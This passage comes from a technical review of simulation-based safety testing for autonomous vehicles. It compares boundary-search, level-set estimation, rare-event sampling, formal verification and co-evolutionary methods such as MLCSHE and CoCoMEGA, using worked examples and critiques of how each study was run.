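| Straight obstacle | 95.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Turning obstacle | 85.0% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Lane changing | 77.5% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
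| Vehicle passing | 94.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Red-light running | 75.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Unprotected left turn | 85.0% | 40.0% | 7.5% |
| Right turn | 85.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Crossing negotiation | 86.0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | **85.4%** | **13.4%** | **7.2%** |

Both sets of scenarios made the controller much safer in these tests. ScenePilot's lower average comes from lane changes and left turns, while ChatScene did better on the two kinds of obstacle. With about 40 test cases per situation, a difference of 15 percentage points is six crashes.

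The retraining produced a separate controller for each situation, so the average doesn't describe one car that can handle all eight. Ruan and colleagues also reported the best of several saved versions, which makes the rates look better than if they had chosen one version in advance. A version qualified if it completed more than 30% of the route, so some of the improvement could come from cars that stop early.

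### Does FREA's boundary depend on the controller?

*FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) had already used a limit on solvability to guide a search. It also trains other vehicles to get in the tested car's way, but it is designed to produce near misses and leave the car a way out. Ruan and colleagues describe FREA's limit as dependent on the controller and their own as physical.

FREA's definition doesn't refer to any particular controller. Let *h* be positive when another vehicle is within a set distance of the car (0.1 m in the main experiments) and negative otherwise. The value of a state *s* is

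*V*\*(*s*) = min_π max_t *h*(*s*_t)

where π now ranges over all possible ways of driving the tested car. If *V*\* is zero or less, at least one of them avoids the collision. Chen and colleagues call the set of all such states the largest feasible region.

The dependence arises because FREA learns this region from 300,000 recorded interactions in which one of two existing programs drove the car. If neither program tried a certain escape manoeuvre, the data contain no direct evidence that it works. Chen and colleagues also found that the learned region changed with the training settings, which they attribute mainly to the limited amount of data. ScenePilot's formula needs no driving data, but its result depends on the assumed braking limits.

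FREA's scenarios depended little on which controller it trained against. A driving system called PlanT crashed in 10% of runs when FREA had trained against a different controller, and in 9% when it had trained against PlanT itself. Without the feasibility limit, the rates were 61% and 45%.

Collision rates can't show whether FREA or ScenePilot is better, because the two have opposite aims. In one town, FREA's vehicles caused a collision in 5.0% of runs, compared with 37.5% for similar vehicles trained without the limit. Chen and colleagues count that reduction as a success, whereas ScenePilot is designed to cause as many avoidable collisions as possible.

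### Three boundaries that are easy to confuse

These methods look for different boundaries, which the car at 50 km/h can illustrate. It needs 12 m to brake and must stop 1.5 m short of the stationary vehicle. It also covers 13.9 m during each second that the detector is late. If the delay is *t* seconds and the car otherwise brakes at once, the vehicle must be at least

*D* = 13.5 + 13.9*t*

metres ahead. The table shows each boundary for this car, leaving out the possibility of steering around the vehicle:

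| Boundary | In the example | What can move it | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where no controller could succeed | Vehicle 13.5 m ahead | Speed, brakes, road surface | ScenePilot and FREA estimate a similar limit |
| Where this controller starts to fail | Vehicle 27.4 m ahead, if its detector is always 1 s late | Any of the above, or any change to the controller, including retraining | DeepJanus, GenBo |
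| Where the detector's outputs start to cause harm | A delay of 0.8 s at 25 m, or 1.9 s at 40 m | Any of the above except retraining the detector | MLCSHE |

Retraining the detector to respond in half a second would move this controller's failure point from 27.4 m to about 20.5 m. The other two boundaries would not move.

ScenePilot is meant to find the failures at gaps between 13.5 m and 27.4 m, where a better controller would stop in time but this one doesn't. With its braking limit of 3.0 m/s², however, it would classify every gap below 32 m as too short for any controller to stop in time, and so reject all of these failures.

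## Estimating or proving the whole unsafe region

A boundary search returns a list of points. DeepJanus lists pairs of similar roads and MLCSHE lists scenarios paired with detector behaviours, but a car on the road will almost always be in a situation between the listed ones. Suppose one point shows that the detector can be 0.8 s late on a dry road, and another that it can be 0.3 s late on a flooded one. Engineers might guess that the limit on a damp road lies in between, but from the list alone they can't rule out a separate patch of failures there or tell how much of the boundary is missing.

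A map of the whole unsafe region would fill these gaps by labelling every situation safe or unsafe and showing how uncertain each label is. A mathematical proof would remove that uncertainty for every situation it covers. Engineers settle for a list largely because neither is practical for a complete driving system.

### Simulating where the verdict is least certain

The usual way to draw such a map is level-set estimation with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a quantity at untested points and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The standard deviation is small near existing simulations and larger further away. Here the quantity is the signed margin that falsifiers use, so the unsafe region is wherever the margin is below zero.

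Let μ(*x*) be the predicted margin at point *x* and σ(*x*) its standard deviation. The straddle rule, which Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, use as a benchmark, runs the next simulation where this score is highest:

*a*(*x*) = 1.96 σ(*x*) − |μ(*x*)|

A point scores well if its predicted margin is close to zero and the prediction is uncertain. A positive score means the 95% interval around the prediction includes zero, so it isn't yet clear whether the point is safe.

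For example, suppose a stationary vehicle is 25 m ahead, the detector is always 1 s late, and only the car's speed varies, from 30 to 70 km/h in steps of 5. If the car can't stop in time, the margin counts the extra metres it would have needed as negative. Simulations at the two ends give margins of 10.8 m and −19.6 m. In one of the simplest Gaussian processes, Brownian motion, the prediction is a straight line between neighbouring simulations at speeds *a* and *b*. With a suitable scale, the standard deviation at speed *v* is √((*v* − *a*)(*b* − *v*)/(*b* − *a*)). The speeds nearest the predicted boundary then score as follows:

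| Speed (km/h) | Predicted margin (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 7.0 | 2.1 | −2.9 |
| 40 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 45 | −0.6 | 3.1 | **5.4** |
| 50 | −4.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 55 | −8.2 | 3.1 | −2.2 |

The rule picks 45 km/h, where the simulation gives a margin of 1.2 m. After an update, the only speed with a positive score is 50 km/h, and a simulation there gives −2.4 m. After four simulations, all nine speeds are classified as safe or unsafe. A straight line between the last two results crosses zero at 46.7 km/h, which matches the limit from the braking formula.

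### Knowing when to stop

A Gaussian process can also show when further testing is no longer worthwhile. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard rule, which classifies a point as above the threshold if μ − βσ exceeds it, below if μ + βσ is less than it, and undecided otherwise, where β sets how cautious the rule is. The paper's own method stops testing when the probabilities of misclassifying each candidate point add up to a small enough total. In the speed example the total is about 0.8%, so all nine classifications are correct with a probability of at least 99%, provided that the Gaussian process describes the margin well.

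They also allow a tolerance around the threshold, inside which the exact verdict doesn't matter. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) adopts an alternative to the straddle rule, which is to test the point where the two verdicts are closest to equally likely. Without this tolerance, a search that follows the alternative rule with noisy results can keep returning to a point almost exactly on the threshold and neglect the rest.

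The guarantee gets much harder to obtain as the number of candidates grows. The coarse grid for MLCSHE's 29 settings has 537 million points. Being 95% sure of all of them would require an average chance of error per point below one in ten billion.

### Jumps and random outcomes

The speed example was easy because the margin fell smoothly. If the simulator ends each run at the moment of collision, every crash has a gap of zero and a margin of −1.5 m, whether the car was travelling at 50 km/h or 70 km/h. The line from 10.8 m to −1.5 m then crosses zero near 65 km/h, far from the real limit. Starting from the same two simulations, the straddle rule tests 65, 60, 55, 50 and 45 km/h in turn. It needs seven simulations to classify all nine speeds, only two fewer than testing every speed.

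Betti and colleagues discuss this weakness. Gaussian processes tend to smooth out sharp changes, and if the output jumps straight from a clear pass to a clear failure, it may never equal the threshold. They instead ignore the size of the margin and train a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between points labelled safe and unsafe. This gives some support to MLCSHE's choice to use only the labels too, although the reason for that choice was different.

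Their method spreads new tests along the whole estimated boundary. In experiments on winding two-dimensional boundaries, with 200 different starting samples, methods that tested the points closest to the estimated boundary kept returning to the same stretches. Measured by the largest distance between the true and estimated boundaries, they did worse than random sampling. Their overall classification scores could still be fairly good, so a high share of correct classifications doesn't mean a search has found the whole boundary.

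The two-dimensional searches used 100 to 150 evaluations. Betti and colleagues also tested boundaries with up to six inputs, where their method's advantage grew. Another test simulated a ball rolling over hilly ground, with three inputs. All these systems are deterministic, and Betti and colleagues leave random outcomes to future work.

A Gaussian process can allow for randomness, usually by assuming that repeated results follow a bell curve. But a predicted mean margin of zero then marks the point where half the runs fail. To find where 10% fail, engineers would have to look for a mean margin of 1.28 times the standard deviation of the reruns, or 0.64 m if the standard deviation is 0.5 m. The bell curve also describes some CARLA scenarios poorly, such as the junction where identical reruns ended in four different ways.

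### Part-X: dividing the space into boxes

One model for the whole space can blur a sharp change, so *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) divides the space into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process in each. It labels a box safe if the predicted margins there are all clearly positive, and unsafe if they are all clearly negative. It splits undecided boxes into smaller ones and tests those further. The method still runs some simulations in labelled boxes, and reopens any box whose label no longer fits the results.

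The main test used a simulated F-16 fighter with an automatic system that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. The search varied the initial roll, pitch and yaw. Each run had up to 5,000 simulations, and there were 50 runs for each starting altitude:

| Starting altitude (ft) | Part-X runs that found a crash | Random sampling runs that found a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
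| 2,338 | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 2,400 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

At 2,300 ft, the two methods' estimates of the unsafe volume differed by about 1%, and Part-X's interval was roughly eight times narrower. At 2,338.5 ft, Part-X found no crash but estimated a tiny unsafe volume, with an interval that included zero. Pedrielli and colleagues call such results inconclusive and leave the engineer to decide whether to test further. A falsifier that found no crash would give the engineer much less information for that decision.

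Part-X also comes with a guarantee, which limits how much of the space it has labelled wrongly. The proof assumes that the margin is smooth within each piece of the space, that the Gaussian process has the right settings, and that the same input always gives the same result. The limit for a box with *n* simulations depends on

δ = [ln(1/*p*) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln *n* + 1] / *n*

where α is the accepted chance that the statement is wrong and *p* is a probability attached to the label. Even in the best case, with *p* equal to 1 and α at 0.05, δ is 0.86 for 10 simulations and 0.13 for 100. The proof then multiplies (1 − δ) over all the boxes. With ten boxes of 100 simulations each, the result is 0.24, so the limit on mislabelled volume would hold with a guaranteed probability of only 24%. Part-X's estimates were much better than that in practice, but the F-16 results are stronger evidence for them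 than the theorem is.

Using boxes also takes many simulations in high-dimensional problems. Pedrielli and colleagues required at least 10 simulations to fit the model in an undecided box, and 30 for the F-16. At 10 per box, MLCSHE's 1,300 simulations would cover at most 130 boxes. If the method halved all boxes equally often, each final box would result from about seven cuts, so at least 22 of the 29 settings would keep their full range.

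### Bayesian safety validation: adding how likely each situation is

A map can give common situations the same weight as ones that almost never occur. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) combines the map with a model of how often each situation arises. Its Gaussian process learns from plain pass or fail results and predicts a probability of failure at every point.

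Each round runs three simulations: one where the model is least certain, one near the predicted boundary, and one inside the predicted failure region. The search favours likely situations, but this preference fades over time for the uncertain and boundary points. The boundary search looks for high values of *f̂*(1 − *f̂*), where *f̂* is the predicted failure probability. This expression peaks at *f̂* = 0.5, so the method would need a different one to trace a 10% boundary like MLCSHE's.

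Moss and colleagues measured what each kind of simulation contributes on a test problem with two separate unsafe squares. With 90 simulations, using boundary points alone gave a failure probability estimate that was 94% off. A search that only follows the boundary can trace one unsafe area and miss the other. Exploring uncertain areas alone gave an error of 4.4%, and all three kinds together gave 3.6%. This small gap, averaged over five runs, suggests that most of the accuracy came from exploration.

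They then applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The search varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. It found 571 failures in 999 simulated images and estimated the overall failure probability at 0.58%. Sampling ordinary approaches at random would have produced about six failures in the same number of images. The company behind the aircraft was using this work to supplement its certification with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

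But a "failure" here was an image in which the network missed the runway. No simulated aircraft flew using the network's output, so the map shows where the network makes errors but not where those errors are dangerous. The method could use full flight simulations instead.

Moss and colleagues also tested a decision-making program with random outcomes and a single input. In the harder version, about 0.04% of ordinary runs failed, compared with about 9% of the runs that the search chose. The method gives a confidence interval for the failure probability of random systems like this one. For systems without randomness, it relies on the model's predicted map, which isn't guaranteed to be right.

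### Performance boundaries for automated vehicles

Researchers have used similar surrogate models, which predict the outcome of computationally demanding simulations, to find where automated vehicles start to fail. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) describes three examples. Mullins developed an adaptive search for the boundary of hazardous conditions that uses as few samples as possible. Wang and colleagues (not the team behind MoDitector) fitted a surrogate to a vehicle's safety performance and followed its gradient to the boundary. Batsch and colleagues used Gaussian processes to locate the surface between crashes and non-crashes.

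A gradient makes the search quick when the surrogate is accurate. In the speed example, the margin at 50 km/h is −2.4 m and falls by about 0.76 m for every extra km/h. Dividing the margin by this slope gives an estimated boundary 3.2 km/h lower, at 46.8 km/h, almost exactly the true limit. But if the surrogate's slope is wrong, the search moves to the wrong place. Zhou notes that these methods depend heavily on the surrogate's accuracy. None of them can guarantee the boundary more accurately than the surrogate allows.

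Zhou's own method searches without a surrogate. It tested Apollo in rear-end situations described by four settings: the speeds of the two vehicles, the distance between them and the front vehicle's deceleration. Steps of about 2 km/h and 1 m gave 60,480 scenarios. The search covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios and 97% of those that ended in a crash. Engineers can list every scenario with four settings at this step size, but not with 29.

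### Estimating how often failures occur

Rare-event sampling estimates the probability of failure without mapping the unsafe region. Sharifi and colleagues discuss neural bridge sampling, a method by Sinha and colleagues that expresses a very small probability as a product of larger ones.

Suppose the gap to the vehicle in front falls below 20 m in one run out of ten. One in ten of those runs falls below 10 m, and the same ratio holds at 5 m, 3 m and finally 1.5 m, where the rule is broken. The probability of breaking the rule is then 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With 1,000 independent runs at each step, or 5,000 in total, the estimate would have a typical error of about 21%. Plain random sampling would need more than two million runs to be as accurate. Real searches save less, because the runs at each step start from dangerous cases found earlier and so are not independent.

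The result is a single failure rate, which doesn't identify the conditions that cause the failures. Two cars could each fail once in 100,000 runs, one because its detector is slow in heavy rain and the other because it misses cyclists at dusk. A regulator might use that rate to accept or reject both cars, but an engineer couldn't use it to decide when a monitor should step in. Sharifi and colleagues also object that such methods vary only the scenario, so they don't show how different detector outputs would change the outcome of the same scenario.

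### Proving that a region is safe

Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states instead of sampling individual ones, and calculates a set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach from them. If the calculated set includes no violation, the system is safe from every starting state in the original set.

The calculated set is usually larger than the true one. Suppose one car follows another 20 m behind, and both travel at the same constant speed, somewhere between 10 and 15 m/s. The gap is always 20 m. But an analysis that tracks each car separately finds only that each has moved between 10 and 15 m after one second, so the gap could be from 15 to 25 m. After four seconds the range is 0 to 40 m, and the analysis can no longer rule out a collision. More careful tools keep track of how such variables are related, but they still have to approximate, and the errors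 can build up at every step.

Because of these errors, the analysis may classify a safe case as unsafe, but never an unsafe case as safe, as long as its model of the system is right. In the worst case, as Sharifi and colleagues point out, no safe region remains.

A barrier certificate proves safety without following the system step by step. It is a function *B* that is zero or negative in every starting state and positive in every unsafe one, and that the system's own motion can never carry from one side to the other. For a car that brakes at 8 m/s² towards a stationary vehicle, one such function is

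*B* = *v*²/16 + 1.5 − *d*

where *v* is the speed in m/s and *d* is the gap in metres. While the car brakes, *v*²/16 and *d* fall at exactly the same rate, so *B* stays constant. If *B* is zero or negative when braking begins, the gap therefore never drops below 1.5 m. This covers every speed and distance at once, which no number of simulations could do. But the proof begins when the car brakes, and in a real system that moment depends on the detector.

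Several tools extend these ideas to neural networks. Verisig, by Ivanov and colleagues, rewrites a neural-network controller as a hybrid system, which combines smooth equations with sudden switches, and analyses it together with the machine it controls. NNV, by Tran and colleagues, calculates sets that contain every possible output of a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Tuncali and colleagues use simulations to propose a barrier certificate, then use a solver to check whether it is valid.

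### Has the scaling problem gone away?

In 2023, Sharifi and colleagues rejected formal methods for their purpose. They argued that reachability tools could handle only feed-forward controllers with certain activation functions, which excluded many perception, tracking and prediction networks. Nobody had applied the tools to an industrial system with a neural network in a feedback loop, and they expected serious scaling problems.

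More recent work partly answers this objection. In *RampoNN*, Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) still describe standard reachability analysis for neural networks as slow to scale and too loose. They use networks whose activation functions are built from Bernstein polynomials, which allow much tighter bounds, and they report that this works even for networks with millions of parameters. But the method works only for such networks, so engineers would have to rebuild and retrain an existing detector.

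RampoNN also uses proof to speed up falsification. A control program that can take three paths in each cycle has about 3.5 billion possible path sequences over 20 cycles. RampoNN groups these sequences and calculates limits on the safety margin for each group as a whole. It discards the groups that are provably safe and passes the rest to a falsifier. On a water tank and a car engine, this sped up the search by up to 98%.

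Neither the tank system nor the engine system had a camera. RampoNN's neural network imitates the physics of the tank or the engine, while the controller is ordinary code. An object detector is harder to handle, and faster calculation doesn't solve the problem, because a proof needs an exact description of every image the camera could produce. Engineers can write down the range of water levels in a tank, but not the set of pixel values that make up a wet street at dusk. RampoNN therefore weakens the 2023 objection about network size but not the one about perception.

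A proof could avoid having to model the images by leaving out the detector, as MLCSHE does, and allowing any output within stated limits, such as reporting a vehicle up to 0.8 s late. The result would hold for any detector that stayed within those limits. The proof would still need an exact description of everything downstream, which in Pylot includes other neural networks and a large amount of planning code.

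### Comparing the methods with co-evolution

| Method | Tested on | Simulations per search | Random outcomes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCSHE | 29 settings | 1,300 | Yes, through the share of unsafe neighbours | Nothing firm, since its search breaks the assumptions behind its intervals |
| Classifier of Betti and colleagues | 2 to 6 inputs | 100 to 150 with two inputs | No | Nothing |
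| Part-X | 2 or 3 inputs | Up to 5,000 | No | A limit on mislabelled volume, often weak |
| Bayesian safety validation | 2 inputs, or 1 with random outcomes | 999 for the runway detector | Yes | An estimated failure probability, with an interval if outcomes are random |
| Neural bridge sampling | Scenarios with known probabilities | Fewer than plain random sampling | Yes | An estimated failure probability, but no boundary |
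| Verisig, NNV | Feed-forward controllers | None | Only within fixed limits | A proof for the modelled system, which may call safe cases unsafe |

MLCSHE searched a space of 29 settings but did not map it. A Gaussian process could also take 29 inputs, but with 1,300 simulations almost every point would be far from the nearest result, so the model would correctly mark most of the space as undecided. MLCSHE avoids this by reporting only the places where its simulations happen to be dense.

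Engineers could combine the two approaches by holding a scenario from MLCSHE's results fixed and mapping only two detector settings, such as how late the detector reports a vehicle and how wide it draws the box. In the runway study, the estimated failure probability settled after just over 400 evaluations. At five minutes each, with two running at a time, 400 simulations would take about 17 hours. MLCSHE's budget would allow three such maps, and each could show a limit as fine as 0.8 s, which MLCSHE's wide neighbourhoods blur.

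## Do two populations search better than one?

Evolving scenarios and component behaviours separately complicates a search and uses several simulations on each scenario. It is worthwhile only if it finds more of the boundary than a simpler search with the same budget. Sharifi and colleagues tested MLCSHE against two simpler methods, random search and a standard genetic algorithm.

### The 2023 experiment

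All three methods ran Pylot in CARLA and replaced the object detector's outputs with up to two invented objects per simulation. They used the same 1.5 m rule, threshold probability of 0.1 and fitness function. Random search drew a new scenario and a new behaviour for every simulation. The genetic algorithm evolved complete pairs in a single population. Each search ran 1,300 simulations and took about two and a half days, so the thirty searches, ten per method, took about 75 days in total.

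Sharifi and colleagues compared the methods by counting distinct boundary solutions, which are pairs that pass the closeness threshold and are more than a minimum distance apart. Sharifi's thesis gives the averages over the ten runs, with a column for each closeness threshold:

| Minimum distance | Method | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Random search | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 19.0 |
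| 0.1 | Genetic algorithm | 12.0 | 37.2 | 66.7 | 82.8 | 94.1 |
| 0.1 | MLCSHE | 0 | 39.6 | 166.8 | 247.5 | 315.4 |
| 0.2 | Random search | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 17.0 |
| 0.2 | Genetic algorithm | 3.8 | 9.2 | 18.8 | 26.0 | 29.8 |
| 0.2 | MLCSHE | 0 | 19.4 | 57.5 | 82.0 | 101.6 |
| 0.3 | Random search | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | Genetic algorithm | 1.5 | 3.7 | 8.0 | 11.2 | 12.3 |
| 0.3 | MLCSHE | 0 | 7.9 | 17.9 | 23.1 | 25.6 |

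At a closeness threshold of 0.10, MLCSHE found two to three times as many pairs as the genetic algorithm. Its lead at 0.15 and 0.20 is weaker evidence, because pairs from deep inside the safe region can pass at those thresholds. At 0.03, only the genetic algorithm found any pairs.

MLCSHE had no clear lead during the first tenth of the budget because it used its first 100 simulations on a single generation. After that, the genetic algorithm soon levelled off at the looser thresholds, while MLCSHE was still finding new pairs when its budget ran out. More simulations would probably have widened the gap.

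### One stretch of boundary or many?

Sharifi and colleagues suggest that the genetic algorithm concentrates on one region, while MLCSHE covers more of the boundary because it splits a large problem into two smaller ones.

The results at a threshold of 0.05 fit the first half of this explanation. With a minimum distance of 0.1, the two methods found almost the same number of pairs. Raising the distance to 0.2 removed three-quarters of the genetic algorithm's pairs but only half of MLCSHE's, so the genetic algorithm's pairs must be closer together. The genetic algorithm's success at a threshold of 0.03 also fits, because a pair can pass at that threshold only if the search has run hundreds of simulations near it.

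The experiment therefore gives good evidence that MLCSHE covers more ground than this particular genetic algorithm. It gives much weaker evidence that the second population is the reason, because the two searches differed in several other ways:

| | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|
| Populations | One of 60 pairs | Ten scenarios and ten behaviours |
| Mutation rate | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Crossover rate | 0.85 | 0.5 |
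| Where the settings came from | A textbook chapter | Tuning on two toy problems |
| Rule to keep individuals different | None | Archived collaborators at least 0.4 apart |
| Computer | A desktop | A rented cloud machine |

Sharifi and colleagues credit the archives as well as the split into two populations, because the archives keep a varied set of collaborators. They did not test either feature without the other.

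### A mutation rate a hundred times higher

The difference in mutation rates could explain much of the result. If the genetic algorithm's rate of 0.01 applies to each setting separately, about three-quarters of its children have no mutations (0.99²⁹ ≈ 0.75). Most of its new pairs would then only recombine settings from the 60 random pairs it started with. Such a search would run out of variation and level off early, as this one did, even if a second population offered no advantage.

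In response to this objection, Sharifi and colleagues said that a higher mutation rate could make the genetic algorithm close to random search and much less effective, and that their preliminary tests confirmed this. They used commonly recommended values for the genetic algorithm, but had to tune MLCSHE because cooperative co-evolution has no such values.

This is a reasonable defence against the charge of deliberately choosing a weak baseline. It doesn't show that 0.01 was a good choice for this problem, because there are many rates between 0.01 and a rate high enough to make the search random. A fair comparison would tune both methods with the same effort, and the toy problems needed little enough computation to allow that.

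The difference in computers probably matters less, because every search had the same number of simulations. But the timing of parallel threads can change the outcome of a CARLA simulation, so running all the methods on the same machine would have been safer.

### How certain are the differences?

Sharifi and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the results, and set a significance level of 0.01. They also calculated an effect size, which is the probability that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other. A value of 0.5 means that neither has an advantage. For MLCSHE against the genetic algorithm, the results at the two most informative thresholds were:

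| Closeness threshold | Minimum distance | *p*-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0488 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.0034 | 0.89 |
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.0002 | 1.00 |

The advantage at 0.10 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence at 0.05 is mixed, and the paper's text overstates it. The text counts the result at a distance of 0.2 as significant, although its p-value of 0.0488 misses the paper's own significance level of 0.01. It also reports an effect size above 0.71 for MLCSHE in every comparison, but the value at a distance of 0.1 is 0.51, which indicates almost no difference.

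Sharifi and colleagues did not test the difference at 0.03 because MLCSHE had found no pairs, but its ten runs still count as ten results of zero. With a minimum distance of 0.1, the 95% interval for the genetic algorithm's average runs from 5.9 to 18.1, so its lead there is probably real. Sharifi and colleagues argue that these pairs cover too little of the boundary to be useful for a safety monitor, which is plausible with so few pairs.

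The thresholds only filter the pairs after a search has finished, so every combination of thresholds in the table compares the same ten runs of each method. If one method had a lucky set of runs, it could look better in every row.

### Pairs that share a scenario or a behaviour

The fitness function may itself favour MLCSHE, because it rewards pairs with many simulated neighbours and MLCSHE reuses its scenarios and behaviours. A rough calculation shows how close this reuse brings the pairs to one another. It assumes, as before, that five of the 29 settings are categorical. It also assumes that unrelated numerical settings differ by a third of their range on average, that all three categorical scenario settings differ between unrelated scenarios, and that one of the two object labels differs between unrelated behaviours:

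| What two pairs have in common | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 |
| The same behaviour | 0.33 |
| The same scenario | 0.24 |

In MLCSHE's first generation, every pair shares its scenario or its behaviour with 18 of the other 99. Those 18 are more likely to fall within the pair's neighbourhood, so they may narrow its confidence interval and improve its fitness. Because the 18 pairs are not independent evidence, MLCSHE could find more pairs that pass without locating the boundary any more accurately. This is an inference from the method's design, and Sharifi and colleagues did not measure the effect.

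The genetic algorithm also produces related pairs, because children inherit their settings from their parents. Its results at 0.03 suggest that it clusters its pairs in some areas even more than MLCSHE does, so it is unclear which of the two gains more from the fitness function.

Random search clearly does worse. It scatters its simulations, so few pairs are likely to have the 35 or more neighbours needed to pass at 0.10. It may have simulated plenty of pairs near the boundary that were not counted because it ran too few simulations around each one. Sharifi and colleagues instead conclude from its low counts that the problem is too hard for random search.

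### CoCoMEGA: a test with a different score

A later experiment avoids this problem because its fitness doesn't depend on neighbours. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoCoMEGA, which looks for driving behaviour that changes in the wrong way when the scenario changes. Lionel Briand is the senior author of both this paper and the MLCSHE paper, so the experiment is not an independent check.

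CoCoMEGA evolves one population of scenarios and another of changes to them, such as adding a pedestrian or making it rain. It simulates a scenario with and without the changes and checks the two runs against a rule about how they should differ. One rule requires the car to drive at least 20% slower when there is a pedestrian in front of it. If the car drives at 10 m/s without the pedestrian, it should drive at no more than 8 m/s with one, so driving at 9.5 m/s is a violation of 1.5. The fitness of a combination of scenario and changes is the average violation over the part of the run where the rule applies, and the search maximises it. As in MLCSHE, an individual takes the score of its best combination.

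Yousefizadeh and colleagues tested Interfuser, a driving system that combines cameras and laser sensors, in CARLA. They compared CoCoMEGA with random search and a genetic algorithm, using 200 simulations per run and ten runs per method. Both evolutionary searches had populations of seven, a mutation rate of 0.2 and a crossover rate of 0.8, which removes the largest imbalance in the 2023 experiment. They called a mutation rate of 0.2 relatively high for a genetic algorithm, but considered it useful for keeping variety in a small population. Their reasoning also weakens the case for using 0.01 in the earlier comparison.

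Averaged over many thresholds for severity and distance, CoCoMEGA found 83% more distinct violations than the genetic algorithm and 87% more than random search. With both thresholds at 1.0, CoCoMEGA found 3.8 distinct violations per run, compared with 1.8 for the genetic algorithm and 2.1 for random search. The genetic algorithm did no better than random search at these thresholds, so it was a weak baseline.

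The simpler methods found more violations than CoCoMEGA when mild ones counted and the minimum distance was large. No method found any violations of the rules that fog, rain or sunshine should not change the steering. CoCoMEGA also started slowly, as MLCSHE did, because its first generation combines all seven scenarios with all seven sets of changes. Those 49 combinations use about a quarter of the budget if each counts as one simulation.

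The statistics greatly overstate how certain the advantage is. Yousefizadeh and colleagues report *p*-values below 10⁻³¹ for the overall differences. With only ten runs per method, the exact Mann-Whitney test can't give a value below about 10⁻⁵, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. They got these values by combining the tests at all the thresholds with Fisher's method, which assumes that the tests are independent, but these tests all use the same runs.

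### Two populations without the diversity mechanisms

CoCoMEGA keeps its populations varied in two ways. Fitness clearing finds groups of similar individuals and removes the scores of all but the best in each group, so the others rarely reproduce. The archive of collaborators holds the best individual and then adds those that most increase the archive's diversity.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues also ran a version without these mechanisms. The full version found 91% more distinct violations. Since it found 83% more than the genetic algorithm, the version with two populations but no diversity mechanisms apparently did about as well as the genetic algorithm (1.83/1.91 ≈ 0.96). Dividing averages in this way gives only a rough figure, but another measure points in the same direction. The table shows the average share of five rules for which each search found a violation with a severity above 1.0:

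| | Without diversity mechanisms | With diversity mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| One population | 66% | Not tested |
| Two populations | 56% | 78% |

Each of these averages has a margin of error of about 11 or 12 percentage points, so the difference between 56% and 66% could be due to chance. But there is no sign that a second population helped by itself. At the strictest severity threshold, 1.5, the version without diversity mechanisms reached 34%, the genetic algorithm 40% and the full version 56%.

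These results have two possible explanations. The diversity mechanisms may be mostly responsible, in which case they might help a single population just as much. Or two populations may have a real advantage that appears only when something keeps them varied. Yousefizadeh and colleagues give a reason to expect the second explanation. They point out that combinations built from two populations have much in common, which tends to reduce diversity, and they suggest that the diversity mechanisms compensate for this.

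Testing a single population with the diversity mechanisms would have helped to decide between these explanations. The genetic algorithm took just under three hours per run, so ten more runs would have taken only about 29 hours on the same server.

The result suggests that the second population may not account for all of MLCSHE's improvement. MLCSHE's diversity rule is simpler than CoCoMEGA's, but its mutation rate is much higher, and either could explain some of its lead.

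### Later work

Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, extended CoCoMEGA to compare two versions of the same driving system. Their tool, CoCoMagic, looks for scenarios, and changes to them, that make one version break a rule much more severely than the other. It starts from scenarios based on recorded driving and penalises those that differ too much from them. It again outperformed simpler searches on Interfuser in CARLA, but this result comes from the same group and uses the same driving system as the CoCoMEGA study.

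*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) does include a test with cooperation switched off. Its tool, SLaFE, searches for violations of several traffic laws and reuses scenarios evolved for one law in the search for another. For example, scenarios evolved for traffic-light laws supplied the conditions needed to test a different law. SLaFE found violations more efficiently with this sharing than when it searched for each law separately. But the searches that cooperate all evolve scenarios, each for a different law, so the result doesn't show whether scenarios and component behaviours should evolve in separate populations.

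No one appears to have independently replicated the 2023 experiment or directly compared MLCSHE with a single-population search that has equally good settings and a diversity rule.

### The experiment that would settle it

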